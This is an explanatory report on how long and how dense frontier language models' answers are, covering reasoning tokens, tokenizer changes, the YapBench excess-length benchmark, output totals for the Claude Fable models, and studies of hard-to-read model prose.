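# Style and Verbosity of Frontier Language Models, and How Response Length Changes with Reasoning Effort

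## What do length, verbosity and density mean in a model's answer?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on such models. Some models answer a simple question in a sentence, others in several paragraphs with headings, and some write sentences so dense that a reader has to go over them twice. A developer's new model often writes differently from the one it replaces. The question is whether long or dense writing is a sign of greater ability, a side effect of training, or some of both.

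### Tokens and the three parts of the output

A model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens, and the program that cuts text into them is a tokenizer. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token may be one character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and 100 tokens of English come to about 75 words. Providers usually charge by the token, which is one reason so many published figures on length are token counts.

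Much of what a model writes never reaches the user. Reasoning is text the model writes to work through a problem, either before it answers or between steps. Tool calls are instructions to other software, such as a search engine or a code editor. The visible answer is the text for the user to read. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for programmers, gives an example in which a user asks about the weather in Paris. The model reasons, calls a weather tool, gets back "20°C, sunny" and gives that information in a one-sentence visible answer.

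Providers bill for all the reasoning a model generates. Anthropic never returns its models' raw reasoning. The customer gets either a summary written by a different model or no reasoning text, and pays for the full reasoning in both cases. OpenAI also withholds the raw text. A sample usage record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* lists 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning, leaving 162 tokens, or roughly 120 words, for everything else.

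The same answer can have very different amounts of reasoning behind it. *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 study by the AI developer Nous Research, printed the reasoning of two models whose reasoning is visible when they were asked which continent Brazil is on. DeepSeek R1-0528 wrote 117 words, including a second check of the fact and speculation that the question came from a school assignment. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote 12 words. Both answered "South America", so a user who saw only that answer could not tell the two apart.

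The boundary between the parts can also change. Some Claude models write short notes between tool calls about their findings and next steps. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, Claude Opus 5 returned these notes as ordinary text, while Opus 5.5 returns them as part of its thinking, with the text left empty by default. A count of visible text would therefore be lower for Opus 5.5 even if both models wrote the same notes.

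### One question, three answers

Length is the amount of text. Verbosity is text beyond what a sufficient answer needs, so a long answer to a hard question isn't necessarily verbose. Density is how much information each word carries, so denser sentences take more work to read. Suppose someone asks whether to keep bread in the fridge, and why.

| Version | Answer | Words | What it costs the reader |
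|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | Great question! Many people wonder about the best way to store bread. In general, it is not a good idea to keep bread in the fridge. This is because the starch in bread hardens faster in the cold, which means that the bread goes stale sooner. To sum up, keeping your bread out of the fridge will help it stay soft for longer. | 63 | Time: the answer begins at the thirteenth word, and the last sentence repeats it |
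| Plain | No. The starch in bread hardens faster in the cold, so the bread goes stale sooner. | 16 | Little |
| Compressed | No: fridge-temperature starch retrogradation accelerates staling. | 6 | Effort: a technical term, with a stack of nouns to unpack |

All three give the same advice for the same reason. The compressed version is the shortest, but it helps only a reader who knows that retrogradation is the re-hardening of cooked starch and can work out how "fridge", "temperature" and "starch" each relate to that word. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) treats stacks of three or more nouns, like this one, as one possible mark of compressed language. Changing the grammar can also save words. For example, "the house that the contractors built" is two words shorter than "the house that was built by the contractors".

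An answer with fewer words is not always faster to read. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compared pairs of human and model-written texts and found that words averaged 4.95 characters in the human texts and 5.25 in the models'. The models also used rarer words. The predicted reading time per word was higher for the model-written texts, though predictions are weaker evidence than measured reading times.

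An answer can be both verbose and dense, because verbosity is length beyond what the question needs, while density is how tightly the wording packs information. A model that answers a yes-or-no question with a page of tightly packed technical detail gives the reader too much to read and makes it hard to follow.

### How researchers measure length

The broadest measure is total output tokens, which includes reasoning, tool calls and the visible answer. It is a good guide to what a response costs, but not to how much the user has to read. If a newer model used 2,000 tokens on reasoning and 81 on the rest, its total would be 75% higher than the 1,186 tokens in the earlier sample record, even though it produced half as many tokens outside the reasoning. OpenAI warns that a response can even hit its token limit during the reasoning, in which case the customer pays for it but gets no visible answer.

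The total token count is hard to split into its parts. Nous Research found that many of the separate figures for reasoning tokens were unreliable. Some covered only the rewritten reasoning that the customer received, and others were larger than the total for the whole response. The study therefore mostly used billed tokens as a stand-in for effort.

For the visible answer, anyone can count words or characters. But a raw count does not separate the necessary from the needless. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, built a benchmark called YapBench to do this. It has 304 English prompts for which a short answer is enough: 126 factual questions, such as the capital of Australia; 118 requests for a single line of code or a command; and 60 inputs that are empty of content or too vague to act on, such as the lone word "help". For each prompt the team wrote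 a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest that is still correct and clear. A model's score on a prompt is the number of extra characters:

excess length = max(0, length of the response − length of the minimal answer)

The team took the median score within each group of prompts, so that a few very long responses could not dominate, and then averaged the three medians. The typical excess varied about tenfold across 76 models.

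In the bread example, such a score detects padding but not density. With the plain answer (83 characters) as the minimum, the padded answer (325 characters) has an excess of 242, while the compressed answer (65 characters) scores zero, the same as the plain one. The choice of unit matters, because the compressed answer has over 60% fewer words than the plain one but only about a fifth fewer characters. The method also needs questions with an agreed short answer, so it cannot measure how much of a ten-page legal analysis was necessary.

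### Why token counts do not carry over between models

Borisov and colleagues counted characters because models with different tokenizers can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said the new tokenizer could turn the same input into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the content. Anthropic's *Pricing* now gives the increase as about 30% for Claude 4.7 and later models.

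Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, checked this by running several documents through both the older tokenizer of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the newer one of Claude Sonnet 5 (*What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*, 2026).

| Text | Tokens, Sonnet 4.6 | Tokens, Sonnet 5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights, English | 2,356 | 3,341 | 1.42 |
| The same, Spanish | 3,572 | 4,747 | 1.33 |
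| The same, Mandarin Chinese | 3,334 | 3,360 | 1.01 |
| A long file of Python code | 44,014 | 56,113 | 1.27 |

Opus 4.7 gave almost the same counts as Sonnet 5. The English figure is above 1.35, the top of Anthropic's range. Willison's earlier test also exceeded that range, with 7,335 tokens on Opus 4.7 and 5,039 on Opus 4.6, a ratio of 1.46.

At the ratio for English, an answer that takes 400 tokens on Sonnet 4.6 takes about 570 on Sonnet 5, even if the words are identical. Anthropic tells customers not to reuse token counts from earlier models. Visible text can be measured in words or characters instead, which are the same units for every model. Hidden reasoning is harder to compare because outsiders have only its token count, and they cannot correct that count exactly without knowing how much of the reasoning is English, code or something else. Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.7 reasons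 more than Opus 4.6 at higher effort settings, so a rise in tokens between those two models may reflect both a change in how text is split into tokens and a real increase in writing.

### How developers train a model

Developers build a model in stages, and each stage can change how the model writes. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes an enormous collection of text, including web pages, books and computer code, and predicts the next token at each point. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more likely next time. A model fresh from pretraining can continue almost any document, but it is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

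Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers collect prompts with good answers, written by people or other models, and train the model to reproduce the answers. The model learns their tone, layout and length along with their content. If the examples tend to run to four paragraphs and a bulleted list, the model's own answers will tend to do the same.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements instead of example answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any answer. The main model then writes new answers, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Any preference the raters had can pass into the model this way, including a preference for longer text, which researchers call length bias.

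A reward model only approximates the judgments of the people whose preferences it was trained on, and it can give unusual text a high score for bad reasons. Developers therefore often add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This KL penalty lowers the reward as the model's next-token probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The weaker the penalty, the further the writing style can drift from the original, either because the drift raises the reward or because nothing in the reward discourages it.

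Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. The model gets a task, such as a maths problem with a known solution or code that has to pass a set of tests. It writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and it earns a reward if the answer passes. Nous Research says that maths is used heavily in training reasoning models partly because the answers are easy to check. In RLVR's basic form, the reward depends only on the result, not on how long the reasoning was or whether a person could follow it.

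Capability and training overlap as explanations of how much a model writes, because all of a model's abilities come from some kind of training. Cutting the extra text can help tell them apart. If a model solves more problems because it writes more, it should solve fewer when its text is cut. If raters or reward rules merely favoured the extra text, or never discouraged it, a developer should be able to remove it without losing anything. Both explanations can apply to a single response, for example when the model needed its 1,000 tokens of reasoning but the user did not need the fourth paragraph of the answer.

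## Are newer models writing more, or only thinking more?

In 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the average length of models' total output on benchmark questions had been growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year for models without a separate reasoning stage and about 5 a year for reasoning models. At those rates, an average of 500 tokens per question would grow in two years to about 2,400 for models without a reasoning stage and 12,500 for reasoning models.

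Tokenizer changes cannot explain growth that fast. In Willison's tests, the newer Claude tokenizer produced at most 1.46 times as many tokens as the older one for the same text. Developers also change tokenizers only occasionally, while Epoch's growth rates apply to every year.

Neither rate shows how much more people have to read. The rate for reasoning models includes both reasoning and visible text. The rate for other models covers only visible text, but these models have no separate reasoning stage, so they have to do their working in the answer. On a hard maths problem, a newer model may write out more steps. Visible answers to questions that need no working are a better test of whether models have become wordier.

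### Visible answers to simple questions

YapBench, the January 2026 benchmark of excess length, provides such a test. Borisov and colleagues sent its prompts to 76 models without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer can place before the user's message). They excluded hidden reasoning and formatting marks from the count.

The kind of excess varied with the prompt. When the team asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, replied only "Jupiter". Google's Gemini 3 Pro added the planet's mass, its diameter and the number of Earths that would fit inside. When asked for the Git command that shows the status of a folder, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "git status" along with an explanation, sample output and several variations. When the whole message was "42", Gemini 3 Flash wrote about Douglas Adams's novel, the element molybdenum, rainbows,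 the baseball player Jackie Robinson, Spider-Man and the computer code for an asterisk.

GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest score, with a typical excess of 23 characters. GLM-4.5, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had the highest, at 1,427. Of the 76 models, 67 scored between 51 and 558.

Newer models were slightly wordier on average, but the evidence for a trend is weak. Among the 57 models with available release dates, the correlation between release date and excess length was 0.21, which means a linear trend accounts for only about 4% of the variation in excess length. If there were no underlying relationship, a correlation at least this far from zero would still occur about one time in nine.

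The number of extra characters written by OpenAI's main models rose and then fell over successive releases. The table lists the models in order of release and gives the median number of extra characters for each kind of prompt, with the average of those medians in the last column.

| Model | Year | Vague or empty input | Factual question | One line of code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
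| GPT-4 | 2023 | 44 | 28 | 82 | 51 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2023 | 79 | 63 | 616 | 253 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 58 | 49 | 396 | 167 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 93 | 84 | 328 | 168 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 273 | 9 | 21 | 101 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2025 | 214 | 44 | 78 | 112 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 190 | 50 | 21 | 87 |

The average rose elevenfold from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo, then fell by about two-thirds by GPT-5.2. The differences among the averages for the last three models are within the margin of error. The decline after GPT-4 Turbo came almost entirely from the coding requests. GPT-4 Turbo typically added about 600 characters of other text to a one-line command, and GPT-5.2 added about 20. On vague input such as "help", excess text increased, and GPT-5 wrote 15 times as much of it as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Whether OpenAI's models have become wordier therefore depends on the type of request.

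Other developers' models also moved in both directions, even within one company. In every row below, the gap between the two scores is larger than their uncertainty.

| Developer | Earlier model | Excess | Later model | Excess | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 540 | Gemini 3 Pro | 226 | −58% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 228 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 476 | +109% |
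| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285 | +43% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 401 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 333 | −17% |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | GLM-4.7 | 66 | −95% |

Z.ai's change is the most striking. GLM-4.5 was the wordiest model in the comparison, and GLM-4.7, released later the same year, was the fourth least wordy.

Stronger models were not consistently worse either. In Anthropic's 4.5 generation, the most capable model, Opus, had the lowest excess (97 characters), followed by Sonnet (285) and the small model Haiku (333). The order was different in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, where the full model had an excess of 168, mini 76, and nano, the smallest, 105. Borisov and colleagues conclude that needless length does not come automatically with scale or ability, and they attribute it to the training that follows pretraining. The scores support the first claim better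 than the second, because they come from finished models and cannot show which stage of training caused the difference.

The same benchmark gives some direct evidence on whether more thinking means more writing, because the team ran 14 models with reasoning on and off. For nine of them, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and the three Claude 4.5 models, the average excess in the visible answer changed by at most nine characters. A few of the others changed a great deal, in both directions. With reasoning on, DeepSeek V3.2's excess halved from 426 to 215 characters, while Alibaba's Qwen-Plus's tripled from 267 to 800.

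A model can reason at length and still give a short answer. When the team sent the single character "1" to Olmo 3.1 32B Think, a model from the research institute Ai2, the model produced several hundred words of reasoning about what the user might want, followed by an eight-word answer: "How can I help you? Ask me anything!"

YapBench's record of the trend stops at the end of 2025. It also uses only prompts with short answers, so it would not show whether a model had become wordier when explaining a tax rule or reviewing an essay.

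### Total output of the Fable models

Anthropic released three versions of Claude Fable, its most capable line of generally available models, between June and November 2026. Testers have measured both the models' total output and their visible answers.

The totals come from Artificial Analysis, which runs AI models through a common set of tests and combines the results into a score, the Intelligence Index. The tests cover office work, programming and scientific problems, and many require the model to use software over many steps. The company also counts the tokens each model produces during the tests. According to *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, Fable 5.2 produced 275 million output tokens at max, its highest effort setting, nearly four times the median of 72.8 million for comparable models.

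Artificial Analysis lists this figure under "Verbosity" and describes the model as very verbose. But for Claude models the figure includes the reasoning, as Willison points out, so it does not show how long the visible answers were.

Artificial Analysis does not divide the 275 million tokens into reasoning, tool calls and visible text, but its timing figures suggest that reasoning can be a large part. It measured a wait of about 232 seconds before Fable 5.2's visible answer began, and an output speed of 103 tokens a second. If the model spent most of the wait reasoning at that speed, it wrote about 24,000 tokens before answering. This is a rough estimate, and the wait depends on the question.

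Total output also rose between the two earlier versions. In its report on the launch of Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the model produced 143.7 million tokens at max effort, about 1.7 times as many as Fable 5, which implies around 85 million for Fable 5. The score rose from 62 to 66, and the average cost of a task rose by 20%, even though Anthropic had cut the price of rereading stored input by three-quarters.

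The increase applies to the highest setting, which customers do not have to use. At low effort, Fable 5.1 used 13.1 million tokens, about an eleventh of its maximum, and still scored 58. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used 12 million at medium effort. Part of the growth in total output may therefore come from developers offering settings that let a model work longer, rather than from newer models needing more tokens for the same task.

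Of the three Fable totals, 85 million, 144 million and 275 million, only the first two can be compared to estimate growth, because Artificial Analysis changed the tests before it measured Fable 5.2. The September results included SciCode and τ³-Banking, which are not in version 5.0.1 of the index, the version used for Fable 5.2. Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, also went from version 2.1 to 4.0.

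The average task cost $3.76 with Fable 5.1 on the September tests and $26.54 with Fable 5.2 on the new tests, about seven times as much, even though Anthropic had cut its input and output token prices by a fifth. Much of the rise in tokens may come from longer tasks.

Scores, like token totals, can be safely compared only within one version of the index. Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Fable 5.1 scored 66, but they took different tests, so the lower score does not mean that the newer model is weaker. Even the same model can have different scores. Claude Opus 5 had 61 points in *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article about the model's launch by the education company DeepLearning.AI, and 63 in the September report from Artificial Analysis.

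### Visible answers of the same models

Fable 5.1's visible answers were also longer than Fable 5's. Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models and vote for the better one, found the newer model wordier and less dense.

Lower density is not necessarily a fault. Katie Parrott and Dan Shipper of the technology publication Every had found Fable 5 powerful but hard to understand. Their review of its successor, *Vibe Check* (Parrott and Shipper, 2026), reports that testers found Fable 5.1's explanations easier to follow, but that it routinely exceeded the word counts they asked for. The extra words may have helped readers in some places by spelling out what Fable 5 had compressed, but going past an explicit limit is harder to defend.

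The direction reversed with Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis compared it with Fable 5.1 on AA-PersonalityBench, a test of how models communicate by default. Every model answers the same 900 questions in English, with no added system prompt. *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (ifanr), reports that Fable 5.2's answers were 43% shorter and used 99% fewer em dashes, which many readers associate with AI writing. The average fell from 6.4 em dashes per answer to about one per 20 answers. Shorter answers explain little of this drop, since the number of em dashes per word also fell by more than 98%.

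Other traits changed along with length. The figures below are percentiles, which rank a model against the others in the comparison but don't measure how much of a trait it has. A model at the 86th percentile for directness is more direct than about 86% of those models.

| Trait | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer first | 36 | 86 |
| Directness | 60 | 86 |
| Information richness | 96 | 47 |
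| Information density | 100 | 55 |

The last two rows suggest that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cut content as well as words. It fell from the top of the density ranking to about the middle, whereas fitting the same content into fewer words would have made its answers denser. According to 爱范儿, Fable 5.2 gives fewer details, lists fewer resources and says less about fine differences between points of view. Some of the missing material was probably padding and some of it useful. The benchmark can't distinguish the two because, unlike YapBench, it has no minimal sufficient answers for comparison.

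Arena found Fable 5.1 less dense than Fable 5, but Fable 5.1 ranked at the very top for density on AA-PersonalityBench. Both can be true if Fable 5 was even denser, but the two organisations may also define density differently. Neither result gives the number of facts per sentence.

Fable 5.2 gives shorter and more direct answers than Fable 5.1, but Artificial Analysis estimated that it would win only 25% of comparisons between the two on naturalness. Anthropic said at launch that testers found the new model clearer than earlier Fable models (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Both findings can be true, because an answer can be clear and still sound stiff. Shorter answers are therefore not necessarily better written.

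Models from different developers also differ in style. The marketing company Graphite took 10,000 articles by human writers and had nine models write 90,000 articles on the same subjects. 爱范儿 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used about 88% fewer em dashes than the human writers, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used almost none. Graphite found nearly 13,000 words, phrases and constructions that were more common in the models' articles than in the human writers' articles, and about 65% of them were distinctive of a single model family. If greater ability led to one way of writing, the leading models should resemble each other more.

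### Which quantity has risen steadily

Total output has the clearer upward trend. Epoch's estimates show it across many developers' models up to 2025, and within one model line, output at the highest setting rose again from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. The evidence for 2026 is thinner because the tests changed at Fable 5.2, so results from before and after aren't directly comparable. Most of the growth is probably in reasoning and tool use, because Epoch found that output grew much faster in reasoning models than in others, while YapBench found little or no trend in the length of visible answers to simple questions.

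The length of the visible answer goes up and down from release to release. It rose and fell at OpenAI between 2023 and 2025, dropped by 95% at Z.ai within a year, and rose and then fell again in Anthropic's Fable line within six months. Each Fable model led the Intelligence Index when it came out, Fable 5 in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and its two successors in September and November. Anthropic's best model could therefore write longer or much shorter answers than the one before it and still lead the index.

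## What makes the prose of recent models hard to read?

Even short answers can be hard to follow. In 2026, users complained about the wording of models' answers as well as their length, and one style became known as "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng links it to coding agents, models that write and test software over many steps. Claudish describes complicated relationships in very short statements, using technical expressions such as "gated on" and "load-bearing". Few people know all the technical fields these expressions come from. Deng built a program that translates Claudish into plainer English, and it drew over a million views on X.

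The most detailed study of hard-to-read prose from recent models is *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, by Thomas Hikaru Clark, Matias Martin and Kyle Mahowald (October 2026). They counted how often models use features of wording and grammar that earlier experiments had linked to slower or more difficult reading.

### Six features that slow readers

The simplest feature is the rare word pair. People read a word faster when the words before it make it likely, so an unusual pair slows them down. Claude Opus 5 wrote "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original", and used the wording four times in one coding conversation. Programmers call a failing test red, so the sentence means that the new tests fail on the old code. Other readers have to work that out from a pair of words they have probably never seen together. Clark and colleagues counted pairs of neighbouring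 words that never occur in a large sample of human text. They also measured how badly a simple statistical model predicted the text when it guessed each word from the two before it.

Long dependencies, such as the link between a subject and a distant verb, strain memory because the reader must remember one word until the other arrives. One of Claude Sonnet 5's sentences begins "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you", with eight words between "guitar" and its verb, "teaches". Longer sentences have room for longer dependencies, so the team adjusted the scores for sentence length when comparing models.

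Object relative clauses without "that" also make the prose harder to read. Claude Opus 5.5 described tests that "check behaviour the old code never reached". Here "behaviour" is the object of "reached" but comes before both the subject and the verb. English usually puts the object after the verb, so such clauses take longer to process. The word "that" after "behaviour" would have signalled that a clause was starting.

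When nouns are stacked, the reader has to work out which words belong together. Claude Sonnet 5 told a user that they had installed "a horror movie soundtrack generator" in their skull. The phrase means a generator of soundtracks for horror movies, but the grammar does not mark that grouping. A newspaper headline quoted in the study, "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim", can be misread as saying that a squad helped a dog to bite someone.

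Models also turn nouns into verbs. Claude Fable 5 told a user to "calendar it", meaning to put it in a calendar. A reader who first takes "calendar" for a noun has to go back and reinterpret it. Many such verbs are familiar, as in "bottle the whiskey", but a new one takes more effort to read.

The last feature is a lifeless subject with a verb that normally needs a living one. For example, one model wrote of puzzle patterns "where this asymmetry bites", meaning where it causes a problem. Readers use the difference between living and lifeless things to work out who is doing what in a sentence, so a mismatch can make them reconsider what they just read.

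Most of these constructions are shorter than the plain alternative, and the same paper includes a training experiment on whether pressure to be brief encourages them. But they are also part of ordinary English. Clark and colleagues' examples include "activities they care about" for the missing "that" and "This process mirrors real-world challenges" for a noun used as a verb. Few readers would find either difficult. A count shows how often a text uses a construction, but not how difficult each case is to read, which can vary a great deal.

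### How often models use them

The study covered 14 models. Nine were at or near the frontier: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Opus 5.5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5; OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna; Z.ai's GLM-5; and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models, two from Meta's Llama 3.1 and three from Ai2's Olmo 3 families. The models wrote in three settings.

| Setting | Model-written text | Task | Human text for comparison |
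|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 120 conversations (12 models, 10 topics) | Casual talk, such as whether to learn guitar at 40 | Film and television subtitles |
| Coding | 45 sessions (9 models, 5 software projects) | Find bugs, fix them and answer questions about the fixes | Posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites |
| Essays | 980 essays (14 models, 7 assignments, 10 essays each) | Persuasive school essays | 2,934 student essays on the same assignments, all with one of the top two marks |

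Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the user in the chats and coding sessions. The team analysed only the visible prose in the final reply to each of the user's messages, excluding code blocks and any notes written between tool calls.

Differences in subject matter could distort a comparison between model and human text. For example, an answer about database software will contain unusual word pairs whether a model or a person writes it. The team therefore made a second comparison by machine-translating every sentence into Japanese and back into English. This keeps roughly the same meaning but replaces the wording, usually with more common forms. If a feature becomes rarer after the round trip, the model could have made roughly the same point in a more ordinary way.

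The table summarises the results for the nine frontier and near-frontier models.

| Feature | Model text compared with its own round-trip translation | Model text compared with human text |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word pairs | More in all three settings, for almost every model | More in all nine models (essays) |
| Lifeless subject with a living subject's verb | More in most cases | More in all nine models (essays) |
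| Noun used as a verb | More in most cases | No general excess reported |
| Object relative without "that" | More in most cases | More in most models (chat) |
| Stacked nouns | More in most cases in chat and coding, with little change in essays | More in most models (chat) |
| Long dependencies | Longer in most cases in chat and coding, but the same or slightly shorter in essays | Longer in most models (chat) |

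The models used fewer object relatives with "that" than the translations did, so they favoured only the version that leaves out "that".

The effects on several features were smaller in the essays than in the chats. Each essay answered a single prompt, while the chats had up to 12 replies, so Clark and colleagues suggest that the dense style may build up over a long exchange. The essays and chats also differed in subject and purpose, so the number of turns is only one possible cause. Comparing the first reply in each chat with the twelfth would be a more direct test.

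Ai2 released Olmo models from different stages of training, which provides some evidence of when the style appears. Round-trip translation changed the writing of the base model, which had only been pretrained, the least. It changed the writing of the instruction-trained model more, and that of the reasoning model, Olmo Think, the most. Olmo Think is small, but its writing changed as much as that of the frontier models, so size alone cannot explain the style. However, this evidence comes from one model family, and the base model wrote only essays, so all three stages can be compared only on essays.

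Newer models are not always harder to read. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons (seven measures in each of three settings). In eight of them, the two models' margins of error did not overlap. The samples were small (ten chats and five coding sessions per model), so some of the other differences may be noise, but chance would rarely produce so many differences in the same direction if the models wrote alike.

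### How much the comparisons show

Translation software tends to replace unusual words with common ones and remove traces of personal style from any text. A novelist's prose would also lose rare word pairs if it were translated into Japanese and back, so a drop in rare word pairs after translation is weak evidence that a model's prose is strange.

The small models provide a partial check. If the drop came entirely from the translator, their texts should have changed about as much as the others, but the writing of the Llama models and of Olmo's base and instruction-following versions changed least. Clark and colleagues did not put the student essays through the translator, so the study doesn't show how much a person's prose changes under the same treatment. They did repeat the procedure through Russian and with a second translation program, but they give only word counts for those repeats,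 not rates of the six features.

Given the same assignment as students, all nine frontier and near-frontier models used more rare word pairs than the students did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally take living ones. This comparison involves no translation, so flattening cannot explain the differences. The difference in rare word pairs may be an underestimate, because the students' spelling was not corrected and misspelled words create pairs that appear in no reference text, which raises the students' count.

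However, the students were in grades 6 to 12, and nobody asked the models to write like them. An experienced columnist might also use more metaphor and rarer combinations than a good student writer. The comparison shows that the models write differently from able students, but not how they compare with skilled adult writers.

The human comparison for chat is weaker still, because subtitles are mostly short spoken lines, while the models gave advice on topics such as renting or buying a home. The extra noun stacks in that advice may partly reflect the topic. The findings on rare word pairs and inanimate grammatical subjects are the firmest, because both the translations and the matched human essays support them.

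### Noun-heavy prose came earlier

Earlier models also wrote dense prose. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, studied OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Meta's Llama 3. They gave each model about 500 words of a human text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with what the person had written next. The main analysis used 8,290 texts, from academic papers to television scripts, and 66 features of grammar and vocabulary.

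GPT-4o used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives) 2.1 times as often as the human writers, and present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", 5.3 times as often. Both pack more information into a sentence. A Llama 3 model, for example, wrote that certain schemes could "reduce deforestation, habitat destruction, and pollution", where a person might have said who was cutting down or polluting what. GPT-4o kept to this style even when the sample it was given was informal speech.

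The vocabulary was just as distinctive. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. Reinhart and colleagues note that such words stand out in a news report or an academic article, though not in fiction.

The Llama 3 base models used most features at close to human rates, while the instruction-tuned versions differed more from humans. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones. Like the Olmo results, these findings suggest that the style comes from training after pretraining.

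*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that, compared with essays by people, models' essays had 14% more nouns, 33% more adjectives and half as many pronouns. Fewer pronouns mean fewer phrases like "I found" or "we tried", which makes an argument more abstract. Even when users asked for minimal edits, the models raised the share of adjectives by at least 40%.

The older style and Claudish are probably different. Reinhart's team found that small Llama models trained on instructions already wrote noun-heavy prose. Clark's team, however, found that a similar Llama model changed little under translation and was among the closest to the students in its word pairs and verbs. The teams used different Llama versions and tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the habits of 2024, such as abstract nouns and "-ing" clauses, came first, and that newer models then added rare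 word combinations and dropped optional words.

### Do readers understand less?

Counts of difficult features are only indirect evidence of how hard a text is to read. A better test is to measure how fast people read the text and how much they understand. Some studies come closer to this test than others.

*The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* used a program trained on recordings of people's eye movements to predict reading times for 496 news articles and for GPT-5.6 Terra's rewrites of them, which kept the facts. The predicted time per word rose from 229.9 to 233.4 milliseconds, or about 1.6% on average. The rewrites were also slightly shorter, so the predicted time for a whole article fell from 117.1 to 115.6 seconds despite the denser wording.

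The more Terra shortened an article, the more the predicted reading time per word tended to rise, which fits the idea that each word of a compressed text takes more effort to read. But the effect is small, and the program's typical error was about 15 milliseconds per word, several times the difference between the two versions. Averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces random error but would not remove a consistent error in how the program handles model-written text. The program was trained on newspaper articles, an Agatha Christie novel and encyclopaedia entries, all written by people.

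That study also complicates the finding on rare word pairs. Terra's rewrites used rarer words than the original articles, but their wording overall was about 6.5% easier to predict from the preceding text. Clark's team found Terra's wording unusually hard to predict, but their statistical model used only the previous two words, while the news study used a language model that took in more of the preceding text. A word that rarely follows the previous two can still fit the paragraph. The tasks also differed, since a news article supplies the facts and much of the vocabulary.

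In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) analysed more than 84,000 conversations about finance and health that US users had with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini between July and October 2025. As signs of trouble, they looked for users repeating an earlier request or saying that an answer was confusing. They measured density as the ratio of nouns, verbs and adjectives to other words.

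Density alone predicted neither sign. In the finance conversations, longer answers were associated with more requests for clarification when they were dense, and with fewer when they were less dense. The two trends crossed at around 150 to 200 words, above which dense answers were associated with more requests than less dense ones. Wang and colleagues warn against treating that range as a general threshold, and the health conversations did not show this pattern.

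Requests for clarification also varied with the reader's purpose. In finance conversations, the odds of such a request were about 2.6 times as high when the user wanted to learn about a subject as when they did not, and about a quarter lower for simple look-ups. A paragraph that is clear enough for someone checking a figure may confuse someone new to the concept. These are associations and can't be attributed to the wording alone, and the conversations predate the nine frontier and near-frontier models in Clark's study. The method also misses users who misunderstood an answer but didn't say so.

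Text edited by a model can seem easier to understand than the original, even when its vocabulary is harder. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026), GPT-3.5 edited 3,000 passages from research papers on language technology. The edited versions had longer and more complex words, which usually slow readers, yet 20 experts who rated a sample of 200 pairs found the edited passages more understandable overall. The editing may have fixed problems that mattered more than the harder vocabulary. GPT-3.5 is an old model and the raters knew the field, so the result is weak evidence of how well a newcomer would understand Claudish. It does show that counting difficult features cannot replace readers' judgements, though a judgement that a passage is clear is weaker evidence than a test of understanding.

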